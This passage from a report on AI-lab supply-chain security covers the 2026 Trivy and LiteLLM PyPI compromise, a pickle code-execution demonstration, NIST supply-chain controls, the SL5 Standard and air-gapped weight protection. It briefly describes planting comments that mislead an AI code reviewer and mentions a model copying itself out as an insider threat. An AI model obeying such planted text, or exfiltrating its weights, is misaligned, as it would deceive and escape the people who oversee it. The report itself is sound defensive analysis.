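That seems the right division of duties, but it leaves the user with less power than the SR family assumes. A lab can inspect, replace or refuse a free package, but it can't demand anything from the maintainer. Depierre's argument is weaker for LiteLLM than for the Python package six, because the company behind LiteLLM sells an enterprise edition and the free package helps it find customers.

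### LiteLLM in March 2026

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source tool for scanning software for known vulnerabilities. Attackers stole a privileged access token from the Trivy project in late February, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The Trivy team disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the attackers could still get in.

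On March 19 attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. Trivy's GitHub component runs the scanner inside other projects' builds, and the attackers also moved 76 of its 77 version tags to malicious commits. Each forged commit copied the author, dates and message of the original. The credential-stealing code ran before the real scan, so users still saw the results they expected.

LiteLLM's build system installed whichever version of Trivy was current. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains that every build step shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. Pinning Trivy to a specific version, isolating the scan or using short-lived credentials would each have made the theft much harder.

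The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, without changing the project's source code or using its release workflow. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, and added a file that Python runs every time it starts. Both versions collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

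Callum McMahon of FutureSearch noticed the malicious versions of LiteLLM because the malware had a bug. The added file launched another copy of Python, which ran the same file and launched another, until his computer ran out of memory. He had never chosen to install LiteLLM. According to *Anatomy of a supply chain attack*, it came with a plugin he was testing for Cursor, an AI code editor. Without the bug, the malicious versions might have stayed up much longer.

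LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the two versions were public for about 40 minutes, and many reports repeat this. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from the first upload until it blocked the package. PyPI's figure is more plausible because the package was still available when McMahon discovered the problem, which Integrity360 dates to 11:48, 69 minutes after the upload. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be about 3,000 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 for all versions.

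Mercor, the data-labelling firm, traced its breach to this attack. For a lab that was one of Mercor's customers, these were the steps between its contract and the fault:

| Step | Relationship | SR controls available to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Lab to Mercor | Paid contract | SR-5, SR-6, SR-8 and SR-13 |
| Mercor to LiteLLM | A free license, as far as anyone has said publicly | None directly, only a contract term about how Mercor manages its software |
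| LiteLLM to Trivy | A free license and an automatic installation | None |

The fault was in the settings of Trivy's build system, three steps from the lab, and a contract covered only the first step. If one of the lab's own engineers had tried the plugin that McMahon was testing, LiteLLM would have ended up on a lab computer with no contract covering any step between the plugin and the fault.

A notification agreement between LiteLLM and Trivy might not have prevented the attack on LiteLLM. Trivy's maintainers published safe versions and guidance on March 20, four days before the LiteLLM upload. The blog post *Trivy Act IV* (Robert) finds that usefully detailed information came only thirteen days after the March 19 attack on Trivy. But the early notice was enough for a project that knew it used Trivy and was ready to replace every credential the scanner could have read.

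Attackers can also suppress a public notice more easily than a supplier's agreed phone calls to its customers. At 12:44 UTC on March 24, the LiteLLM attackers flooded the GitHub discussion of the malware with spam and used a stolen maintainer account to close it as "not planned". Anyone who relied on the project's page for warnings would have seen a closed report.

The malware in Trivy carried the name of TeamPCP, a known criminal group. Aqua Security says the label could be a false flag but finds the link to TeamPCP plausible on technical grounds. Martin reported that Australian police have since charged two alleged members.

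The most quoted estimate of the damage, from the security company CloudSEK, is that the attack affected 2,500 organizations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK cautioned that the figures are a reconstruction of exposure and need independent verification (SC Media, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*, 2026). An organization counts as exposed if the malware may have run there, even if nobody used its credentials.

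The second figure is also more than three times the number of downloads. If a company keeps its own copy, many jobs can install from one download, but CloudSEK may also have counted pipelines that could have installed the malware and didn't. Its list of potentially affected organizations includes Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, which both supply AI labs, but being listed is not evidence of a breach.

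### How deep and how fast

Newer AI tools can bring in dependencies indirectly, as the email-sorting project does with six of its own. LiteLLM's list of people who may have been affected includes users whose agent frameworks or orchestration tools had installed LiteLLM for them. Those users would have missed it if they had reviewed only the packages they chose themselves.

Reviews also go out of date quickly, though how quickly depends on the package:

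| Package | Period | Releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 2025 | 4 feature releases | 3 months |
| Transformers | 2025 | 10 feature releases | 5 weeks |
| LiteLLM | Late January to March 24, 2026 | At least 20 releases | 3 days |

The LiteLLM row comes from the 20 PyPI releases that the company checked after the March attack. They run from 1.81.3, which includes a fix from January 26, to 1.82.6, the last release before the attack. Between the March attack and the October one, LiteLLM went from version 1.82 to 1.107, or roughly one feature version every eight days.

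An annual SR-6 review works tolerably well for PyTorch. A review of LiteLLM finished in March would have been 25 feature versions out of date by October, and the organization had changed how it approved releases in the meantime. A lab could review such a project more often, but keeping up would take a review every eight days, which amounts to reading each release.

### Models that run code

Model-sharing sites have the same problem of missing suppliers. A lab may download open models to compare them with its own or to run experiments, and the uploader is often known only by an account name on Hugging Face.

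Loading a model can also run a program. For years the usual format for PyTorch models was pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call almost any function on the machine. This harmless example shows the problem:

```python
import pickle

class Weights:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("This ran while the file was loading",))

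saved = pickle.dumps(Weights())
pickle.loads(saved)
```

The last line only loads data, yet it prints the message. An attacker would replace `print` with a function that starts another program.

Hugging Face designed its safetensors format so that loading a model file doesn't run code. A safetensors file contains only a header, which lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers themselves. PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, by default no longer runs arbitrary functions when it loads a pickle file. Some model repositories also include Python files because the model has an unusual design, and neither change covers those files. The Transformers package runs them only if the user allows it, but the user has to allow it to load such a model.

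Estimates of how many hosted models are dangerous depend heavily on how "dangerous" is defined. The developers of MalHug, a detection system, monitored more than 705,000 models on Hugging Face and reported in 2024 that 91 were malicious. Protect AI, a security company that scans the site, reported in April 2025 that it had found unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models, out of 1.41 million repositories.

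MalHug found about one malicious model in 7,700, while Protect AI flagged about one model in 27. Both can be right, because a file can use a risky function for an innocent reason. If MalHug's rate held for the models that Protect AI scanned, about 180 of them would be malicious. A lab that investigated every warning would find about one malicious model per 280 warnings, even if the scanner missed none. MalHug may have missed some malicious models, so a larger share of the warnings could be real.

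Scanners miss some malicious models. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two that Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe. The attackers had put their code at the start of a pickle file and deliberately broken the rest. Python ran the malicious instructions before it reached the broken part, but the scanner failed on the file without flagging it.

A lab that banned the pickle format would lose access to some models. A 2025 paper on PickleBall, a safer loader, reported that 44.9 percent of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that about 15 percent of those would not load under a restrictive policy. PickleBall rejected every malicious model in tests, but loaded only 79.8 percent of the harmless ones.

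A lab could accept safetensors files freely and open any other format only on an isolated machine with no credentials or network connection, where it could convert the weights to safetensors. The lab would then not have to trust the uploader or a scanner. SP 800-161 covers this approach under CM-7(6) and CM-7(7), two enhancements about running software in confined environments, but its C-SCRM baseline includes neither.

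### What each remedy repairs

Each of the common remedies for open-source risk supplies something that the SR controls expect a supplier to provide:

| Remedy | What it supplies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's tiered open-source practices | Something to assess when there is no supplier (SR-6) | More tools, some with privileged access |
| Internal mirror | One controlled way to acquire packages (SR-5) | A team to run it, and slower updates |
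| Building from source | Evidence of how a package came from its code (SR-4) | Computing time, and build instructions for every package |
| Fewer dependencies | A list short enough to know well (SR-13) | Engineers' time to write and maintain replacements |
| Paying maintainers or vendors | Somebody who can accept terms and owe notice (SR-5, SR-8) | Money, for each project |
| AI-assisted code review | A reviewer for every release (SR-6) | False alarms, and dependence on another tool |

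None of them restores SR-3(3). A lab can pay LiteLLM's company, but that doesn't bind Trivy's maintainers.

NIST's open-source advice under the 2021 executive order sorts practices into the same foundational, sustaining and enhancing tiers as SP 800-161. An organization starts by getting packages over secure channels from trustworthy repositories and checking them for known vulnerabilities. It later adds analysis of compiled files, and eventually an automated process that scans packages in an internal repository before developers can use them.

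LiteLLM lost its publishing credentials because it ran Trivy, which does the kind of scanning an organization would start with. Scanning is still sound advice, but a scanner is also a dependency, and it often has unusually wide access. LiteLLM planned afterwards to run its tests, security scans and releases in separate environments, so that a malicious scanner would have no credentials to steal. An organization can also follow NIST's baseline without doing any of this. The baseline omits CM-10(1), which restricts the use of open-source software, and CM-8(10), which covers SBOMs for open-source projects.

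An internal mirror lets a lab block a package, but one that copied each new release on request would have delivered LiteLLM 1.82.7 as fast as PyPI did. The mirror also needs a release cooldown, an approval step or a list of exact versions. Listing exact versions takes little effort and mattered a great deal in March. LiteLLM reports that its official container image was unaffected because it was built with fixed dependency versions. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations did not fix a version and so took the newest one.

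People who installed LiteLLM from its GitHub source in March were also safe, because the attackers had changed only the packages on PyPI. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* warns about this kind of mismatch between source and package, which building from source removes. But building from source might not have protected users of Trivy's GitHub component, because anyone who fetched its code by version tag after March 19, instead of by commit hash, would have got the attackers' version.

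A careful engineer could have spotted the forged commits. Many were dated 2021 or 2022 but followed a commit from March 2026, and none had the GitHub signature that the originals had. Building from source therefore works best when someone also examines the commit history.

Building six from source takes seconds because it is a single Python file, while compiling PyTorch can take hours and needs many build tools, each of them another dependency. It probably makes sense for a lab to build from source the packages that run beside the model weights and that few other organizations would be checking.

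Removing a dependency avoids these problems. LiteLLM works with Mistral's models but avoided the malicious Mistral package of May 2026 because it sends requests directly to Mistral's API instead of using the package. However, LiteLLM's engineers have to keep up with API changes themselves.

This remedy works for packages that do a small job, but it is harder to apply to packages that other packages require. Python 2 lost official support in 2020, but the researcher with the email-sorting project still can't drop six without replacing pandas or changing someone else's code. Labs are also unlikely to replace PyTorch to shorten their inventories.

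Paying a vendor to support open-source software can make the SR controls work as intended, because the customer then has a contract, a supplier to review and a party that can be required to notify it. SA-22, the SP 800-53 control on unsupported components, already mentions vendors that sell such support.

Paying customers also did better in both 2026 attacks. Aqua Security's commercial version of Trivy lags behind the free one and takes in new code only after a security review, so it never included the malicious release. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected in October. Separate release systems protected these customers, not the contracts themselves, and a buyer could ask about such systems in an SR-6 review.

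LiteLLM (2026) has since announced a private registry that will give organizations fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before they become public. The company argues that attackers with AI agents can turn a public patch into an attack before users have upgraded. It promises to release every fix publicly eventually. A lab with access could patch its own LiteLLM servers sooner, but early access would not help with a copy that a free plugin had installed on a researcher's laptop unless the lab had already found that copy.

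Labs can also fund the shared infrastructure. Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project with funding from large technology companies, pays for the two PyPI staff who worked with LiteLLM in March. PyPI has since used an automatic quarantine that responds to reports from trusted researchers. That month, the quarantine blocked a malicious version of another package, telnyx, 3 hours and 42 minutes after attackers uploaded it. This was slower than the response to LiteLLM, but it didn't require a PyPI employee to be awake. A lab's contribution here helps protect every package it installs, including those whose maintainers it doesn't know, although the maintainers promise nothing in return.

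Funding matters most where a single tired volunteer maintains something important. An attacker spent more than two years helping the lone maintainer of xz Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, and in 2024 used the trust this had earned to insert a backdoor. Paid help might have made the maintainer less dependent on a stranger. But funding doesn't guarantee good security. LiteLLM had a company behind it, which hired Google's Mandiant to investigate the March attack. Yet in May its staff left an exposed master key active, and the attacker used it in October.

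AI-assisted review is the newest remedy and the only one that might keep up with the pace of releases. If a training image has 300 packages and each publishes a new version every month, the lab has about ten new versions to read a day, or 3,650 a year. At an hour each, that is full-time work for two engineers, and a new version of PyTorch would take far longer than an hour. AI models could read all of them, at a cost that depends mostly on how many false alarms the engineers have to check.

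McMahon's case shows some of what AI models can do. Willison (2026) describes the transcripts of McMahon using Claude to work out what was wrong with his computer. Claude downloaded LiteLLM 1.82.8 into an isolated container, found the 34-kilobyte file with its disguised code, confirmed that the package was malicious and suggested whom to contact at PyPI. But McMahon asked after his computer had crashed, and the file would have been out of place in any Python package. Finding one bad change among thousands of ordinary releases is much harder.

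The October attack on LiteLLM would have been a better test because its malware was compiled, so a reviewer that read only the source code would have seen little. Attackers can also write text in a package to mislead an AI reviewer, such as a comment claiming that a security team has approved the code. A lab should give the reviewer access to the package but not to any credentials that could be stolen, as LiteLLM should have done with Trivy.

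## What more would a lab need against state attackers?

The criminals behind most of the 2026 attacks wanted credentials they could use quickly, and a three-day cooldown would have stopped several of those attacks. An intelligence service that wants a lab's weights can plan for years, recruit the lab's staff, open hardware shipments on their way to the data center, and pressure hardware manufacturers.

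RAND's 2024 report on model weights grades a lab's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
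| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

The Financial Times reported on December 4 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the paper that this is far short of what a lab needs against China (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic called state attackers with new chains of unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its safeguards and said that no frontier developer could stop them (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

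Teams smaller than the ten people RAND had in mind for level 3 can also get in. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September with the help of an Anthropic model. Breaking into a company does not necessarily give attackers access to its weights.

### The SL5 Standard

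In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what level 5 would require. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that works with lab security staff, data center operators and former government officials. Their first draft is an overlay on SP 800-53 with 43 controls from ten families. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings, chips and vetted staff, and is meant mainly for a lab close to automating its own AI research.

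Nine of the 43 entries concern supply chain risk management. Eight come from the SR family in SP 800-53, and SR-13 comes from SP 800-161:

| Entry | What the SL5 Standard adds to NIST's text |
|---|---|
| SR-3(1) Diverse supply base | Several sources for critical components where feasible, and other protections where the market offers too few |
| SR-3(3) Subcontractors | Checks that reach fourth- and fifth-party suppliers |
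| SR-5(2) Assessment before acceptance | Tests on a sample of accelerators, to confirm that their security features work |
| SR-6 Supplier reviews | Continuous review of every supplier against the same criteria |
| SR-9 Tamper protection | Protection wherever an accelerator holds data unencrypted, including its compute cores |
| SR-9(1) Tamper protection over the life cycle | Anti-tamper measures by the chip provider during design, manufacturing and integration |
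| SR-10 Inspection | Physical inspection before first use and periodically, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests |
| SR-11 Authenticity | Lists of approved bidders and manufacturers |
| SR-13 Supplier inventory | All suppliers, ranked by criticality |

All eight SR controls from the catalog are already in the CNSS high selection, so the additions are mostly in the guidance. Six of the nine entries largely refer the reader to SP 800-161, while the other three, SR-5(2), SR-9 and SR-9(1), give specific instructions for accelerators.

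Thiergart and colleagues also leave the blanks in the SR controls unfilled, so a lab that adopted SR-10 would still have to decide which components to inspect and how often.

Five more entries come from the acquisitions family (SA). SA-4 puts the accelerator's security features in the purchase contract, and SA-11 includes checks on where components came from. SA-17 calls for designs that allow more than one supplier. SA-20 covers building a critical component in-house when no outside source is safe enough, and SA-21 covers screening the people who develop hardware for the lab.

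The draft has no entries yet for provenance (SR-4), notification agreements (SR-8), disposal (SR-12) or the component inventory (CM-8). Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full overlay on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which would bring in that level's SR entries. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a companion site, describes Level 6 as a starting point, with some selections changed and some new controls added. NIST's own AI overlays assume only the moderate baseline. The draft also leaves defenses specific to misaligned AI models to later versions, although it treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat.

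### A server's life, from delivery to disposal

Suppose a lab buys a server with eight accelerators for a cluster that will hold its weights.

SR-11 requires the lab to have a way to detect counterfeits when the server arrives. The lab can buy only from approved sellers and match serial numbers with the manufacturer's records. It can also have each accelerator sign a random message with an identity key the manufacturer placed in the chip, which a counterfeit could not do without a stolen key. Under SR-10, technicians compare the boards with a reference sample and look for added parts.

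SR-9 applies once the server is running. An accelerator has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so encrypted storage does not protect them from someone who can probe the chip. The SL5 Standard also calls for the accelerator to block the server's main processor from its protected memory, even if an attacker controls that processor.

Current chips don't fully meet these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area of the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, and commercial designs don't defend against physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads data from a server's memory connections with less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted keys that processors use to prove they are running in a protected state, and showed that an attacker could use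 them to defeat the protection on Nvidia accelerators too. The attack needs physical access to the machine, which a repair technician has.

The same weakness limits schemes that tie weights to particular machines, because they depend on the hardware's proof of its own identity and condition. The security company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that locks weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips (Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

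Valid signatures are a problem for firmware too. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, which stops an intruder in the lab from installing their own version but doesn't stop an intruder at the manufacturer. In 2022, Lapsus$, the group behind the Okta breach, stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. Those certificates were for Windows software, not accelerator firmware, but a chip maker's signing keys are clearly a target. The lab could also test each firmware release on a few isolated machines and record the hash of the version it approves. Checking the hash would catch a substituted file, but the tests would catch a malicious release only if they happened to trigger its hidden behavior.

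Large clusters need constant repair. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 accelerators, and attributed most of them to hardware. When a part fails, the vendor may want it back and may send a refurbished replacement. SR-11(2) covers control over parts that are away for repair, but a lab can't monitor a part while the vendor has it, so it should inspect and test every returned or replacement part as if it were a new delivery. It also shouldn't let the vendor's technicians work on the machine unsupervised.

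Disposal under SR-12 depends on the part. Accelerator memory loses its contents without power, so a failed accelerator is unlikely to still hold the weights, though its firmware and keys may interest an attacker. A solid-state drive that stored a copy of the model is a much greater risk because it keeps its data without power. The lab should encrypt each drive from its first day and destroy the key when the drive leaves service. For the most sensitive clusters, it should shred the drive too. Warranty terms often require the customer to return a failed drive, so the lab has to buy the right to keep it before it fails.

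### What inspection can detect

Inspection works best against changes made after manufacturing, because the lab can compare a part with a reference sample. X-rays can show an extra component on a circuit board, and electrical tests can show that a part draws an unusual amount of power. If someone altered the chip's design, the reference sample would have the same alteration.

Very small changes to a chip can also escape notice. Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that they could sabotage a design for a chip's random number generator by changing only the doping of some transistors, meaning the impurities that control how silicon conducts. The wiring looked the same, and the altered design still passed its built-in self-test. Other researchers later found a way to see such changes with an electron microscope, but it destroys the chip by stripping it layer by layer, and a chip such as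 Nvidia's Blackwell has 208 billion transistors to inspect.

The lab therefore has to rely on samples, and the SL5 Standard asks only for a sample in its accelerator tests. For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the chance that a random sample includes at least one altered chip is:

| Altered chips in the cluster | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
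| 1 | 0.3% | 3% |

These figures hold only if the inspector recognizes an altered chip on sight. Inspecting all 100,000 at half an hour each would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people, and would still miss anything the method can't detect.

Ten altered accelerators may not be enough to steal a large model, since each usually holds only a slice of the weights. A storage server can hold the whole model, and a network device may carry every slice in turn. A lab has far fewer of these devices than accelerators, so it would do better to inspect all of them and sample the accelerators. It is also easier to limit the damage from rare tampering than to detect it. If an altered chip has no way to send data out, the attacker gains little from it beyond sabotage.

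### Why more chip suppliers may not help

A lab can partly meet SR-3(1) by using accelerators from several designers, as Anthropic does with Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. But TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the leading chips of all four companies, and almost all the high-speed memory next to the processors comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A lab can't fund an alternative to TSMC. Moving training jobs between chip designs also takes months of engineering, so a second supplier may be little use in an emergency. The standard accommodates these limits by calling for diversity "where feasible".

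Diversity also protects a lab's chip supply better than it protects the secrecy of its model weights. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a state has compromised any one designer's chips, independently of the rest. A lab that depends on a single designer has a 5 percent chance of losing its whole supply. If it runs copies of the same model on chips from all four, it can keep working after one fails, but the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights rises to about 19 percent.

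Adding suppliers makes theft harder only if an attacker has to defeat all of them. Thiergart and colleagues apply this to the links between buildings, where traffic has to pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers. With the same 5 percent figure, an attacker would have compromised both 0.25 percent of the time. A lab can't do the same with accelerators, because whichever chip does the arithmetic needs the weights unencrypted.

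The lab's remaining influence comes during chip design, because chip makers have to add security features before they send a design for manufacturing. Under SA-4, the lab writes its requirements into contracts at that stage. This works better for Google or Amazon, which design chips for their own data centers and know their largest customers, than for a smaller lab that waits to buy whatever Nvidia sells.

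### What an isolated network keeps out

The SL5 Standard puts model development, training and internal use on an *air-gapped* network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. Inside it, smaller "weight enclaves" contain the systems that need direct access to the weights. Code must pass testing and be signed before it runs in an enclave. This would be a large change for some labs. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

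Isolation would have blocked the damage in most of the incidents so far. The malicious LiteLLM packages sent stolen credentials to an outside server, which an isolated machine can't contact. An attacker with an employee's login, as in the Okta breach, couldn't use it remotely. Outsiders also couldn't send the message that triggers Log4Shell or direct the SolarWinds backdoor. Isolation also eases the conflict between cooldowns and urgent patches, since outside attackers can't reach the unpatched software.

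Every file imported into an air-gapped network still brings its own risk. Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn't Remove the Supply Chain* points out that the gap controls the route that packages, container images and model weights take but has no effect on their contents. Sonatype sells tools for checking those contents, but the argument doesn't depend on its products. Malicious code can do harm without any outside connection. Around 2010, the Stuxnet worm crossed into isolated control systems at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, probably on a USB drive, and damaged centrifuges there. Some of its files carried valid signatures made with stolen certificates. In a lab, a poisoned update to PyTorch could quietly spoil training runs, weaken an access check for an insider to use later, or hide pieces of data in files that the lab routinely exports.

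All software enters through an internal mirror of approved packages, so whoever runs the mirror has to judge each package correctly. Training data is harder to check because there is so much more of it. The standard requires external data to stay in a separate staging area until automated detectors clear it, with people reviewing whatever the detectors flag. Suppose a lab imports ten million documents a day and the detectors flag one in a thousand. At a minute each, the 10,000 flagged documents would occupy 21 reviewers full time. The standard allows sampling, so reviewers don't have to check every flagged document. Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available detectors are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, so staging mostly limits carelessness and known attacks.

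The last barrier is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. For a model of one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the weights take up 2 terabytes. A thief might compress them to a quarter of that size at some cost in quality:

| Outgoing limit | Full weights | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
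| 0.1 megabits per second | 5 years | 1.3 years |

The thief would need the whole connection for all that time, crowding out legitimate work, and would then have to get the copy across the air gap. This is one of the few defenses that work even if the malicious package was signed, scanned and approved.

Limiting the data that leaves the isolated network works only if the model's useful output is much smaller than the model. A popular chat service that wrote 750 billion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes each, would send out 3 terabytes daily, which is more than the size of the weights. The public also can't reach the isolated network, so a lab that sells access to the model has to keep another copy on connected machines, and a spy would go after that copy. The standard therefore protects a model well during training and internal use, but much less once the lab releases it as a product.

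### What isolation costs

Nobody has published a measurement of how much an air-gapped network would slow a frontier lab. It would slow people who work directly with weights the most. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding environments, such as notebooks, from the enclaves, because all code must be tested and signed first. Suppose a researcher who studies a model's inner workings makes 20 small changes to an experiment each day, and each depends on the result of the one before. If approval takes two hours, she gets through four a day, and a week's work takes five weeks. Faster automated approval would shorten the delay, but it would also check less.

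Work that doesn't need the most sensitive weights would be less affected. Outside the enclaves, researchers and AI models can run code that humans have not fully reviewed, as long as it stays in a confined environment with limited privileges.

The rules for buildings and people are stricter than they first appear. Every access point to the network has to be inside a hardened zone without windows or wireless devices. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels, the one for people who look after model weights, may enter without an escort, and two of them have to be present at all times. Read literally, the rules would require an ordinary researcher with a desk in the zone to have that clearance or a constant escort. A later draft will presumably have to separate the offices from the machine rooms.

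Each enclave must also fit in one building complex. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, and a lab that did this under the SL5 Standard might have to carry encrypted drives between sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a form of training that combines results from different sites once a day, but they call the idea speculative and list the whole question as open.

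### Is level 5 premature or impractical?

A lab could reasonably say that it has more urgent work, since a company that a three-person firm can break into gains more from revoking old credentials than from X-raying circuit boards. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to prepare now because chips and secure buildings take years. It wants them to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029, without having to run at that level today. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* sets the goal of being able to switch to level 5 within three to six months of a decision. It also predicts that, on the current path, labs will automate AI research before they reach level 5.

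The reply is convincing for buildings and chip designs but weaker for people and habits. Six weeks after an attack showed the need for one set of installer settings, OpenAI had not finished putting them on its employees' devices. A lab that had never imported software through a staging area, or done a week's research without the internet, would probably need much longer than six months to change everything at once. It could practice on one small cluster first. A supplier inventory or a review of subcontractors needs no long preparation, so a lab has no reason to wait until 2028 to start on those.

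A harder objection is competition. Isolation, tighter supply chain controls and narrower staff access could all slow model development, as Mehta notes, and a lab that accepted the delay alone would fall behind rivals that didn't. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this pressure and ask labs for designs that give the same protection with less burden. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A common rule would remove the disadvantage among American labs but not against foreign ones, although a lab keeps little of its lead anyway if a foreign state can copy its weights.

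A lab can't put every defense in place by itself. The best encryption devices and the government's trusted chip factories are mostly closed to companies without government work, and a private background check can't draw on classified files. The SL5 Standard calls its vetting scheme the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearances, but leaves open whether it is enough. Hiring helps somewhat. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting from American intelligence agencies. A former CIA officer knows how spies work, but has no more legal power to search records than any other employee.

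For this reason, several proposals make the government responsible for part of the work. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) calls for a national program to reach that level, and *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Labs may hesitate to accept, because the agencies best placed to vet their staff and inspect their hardware include the Defense Department, which spent much of 2026 in court defending its decision to exclude Anthropic.
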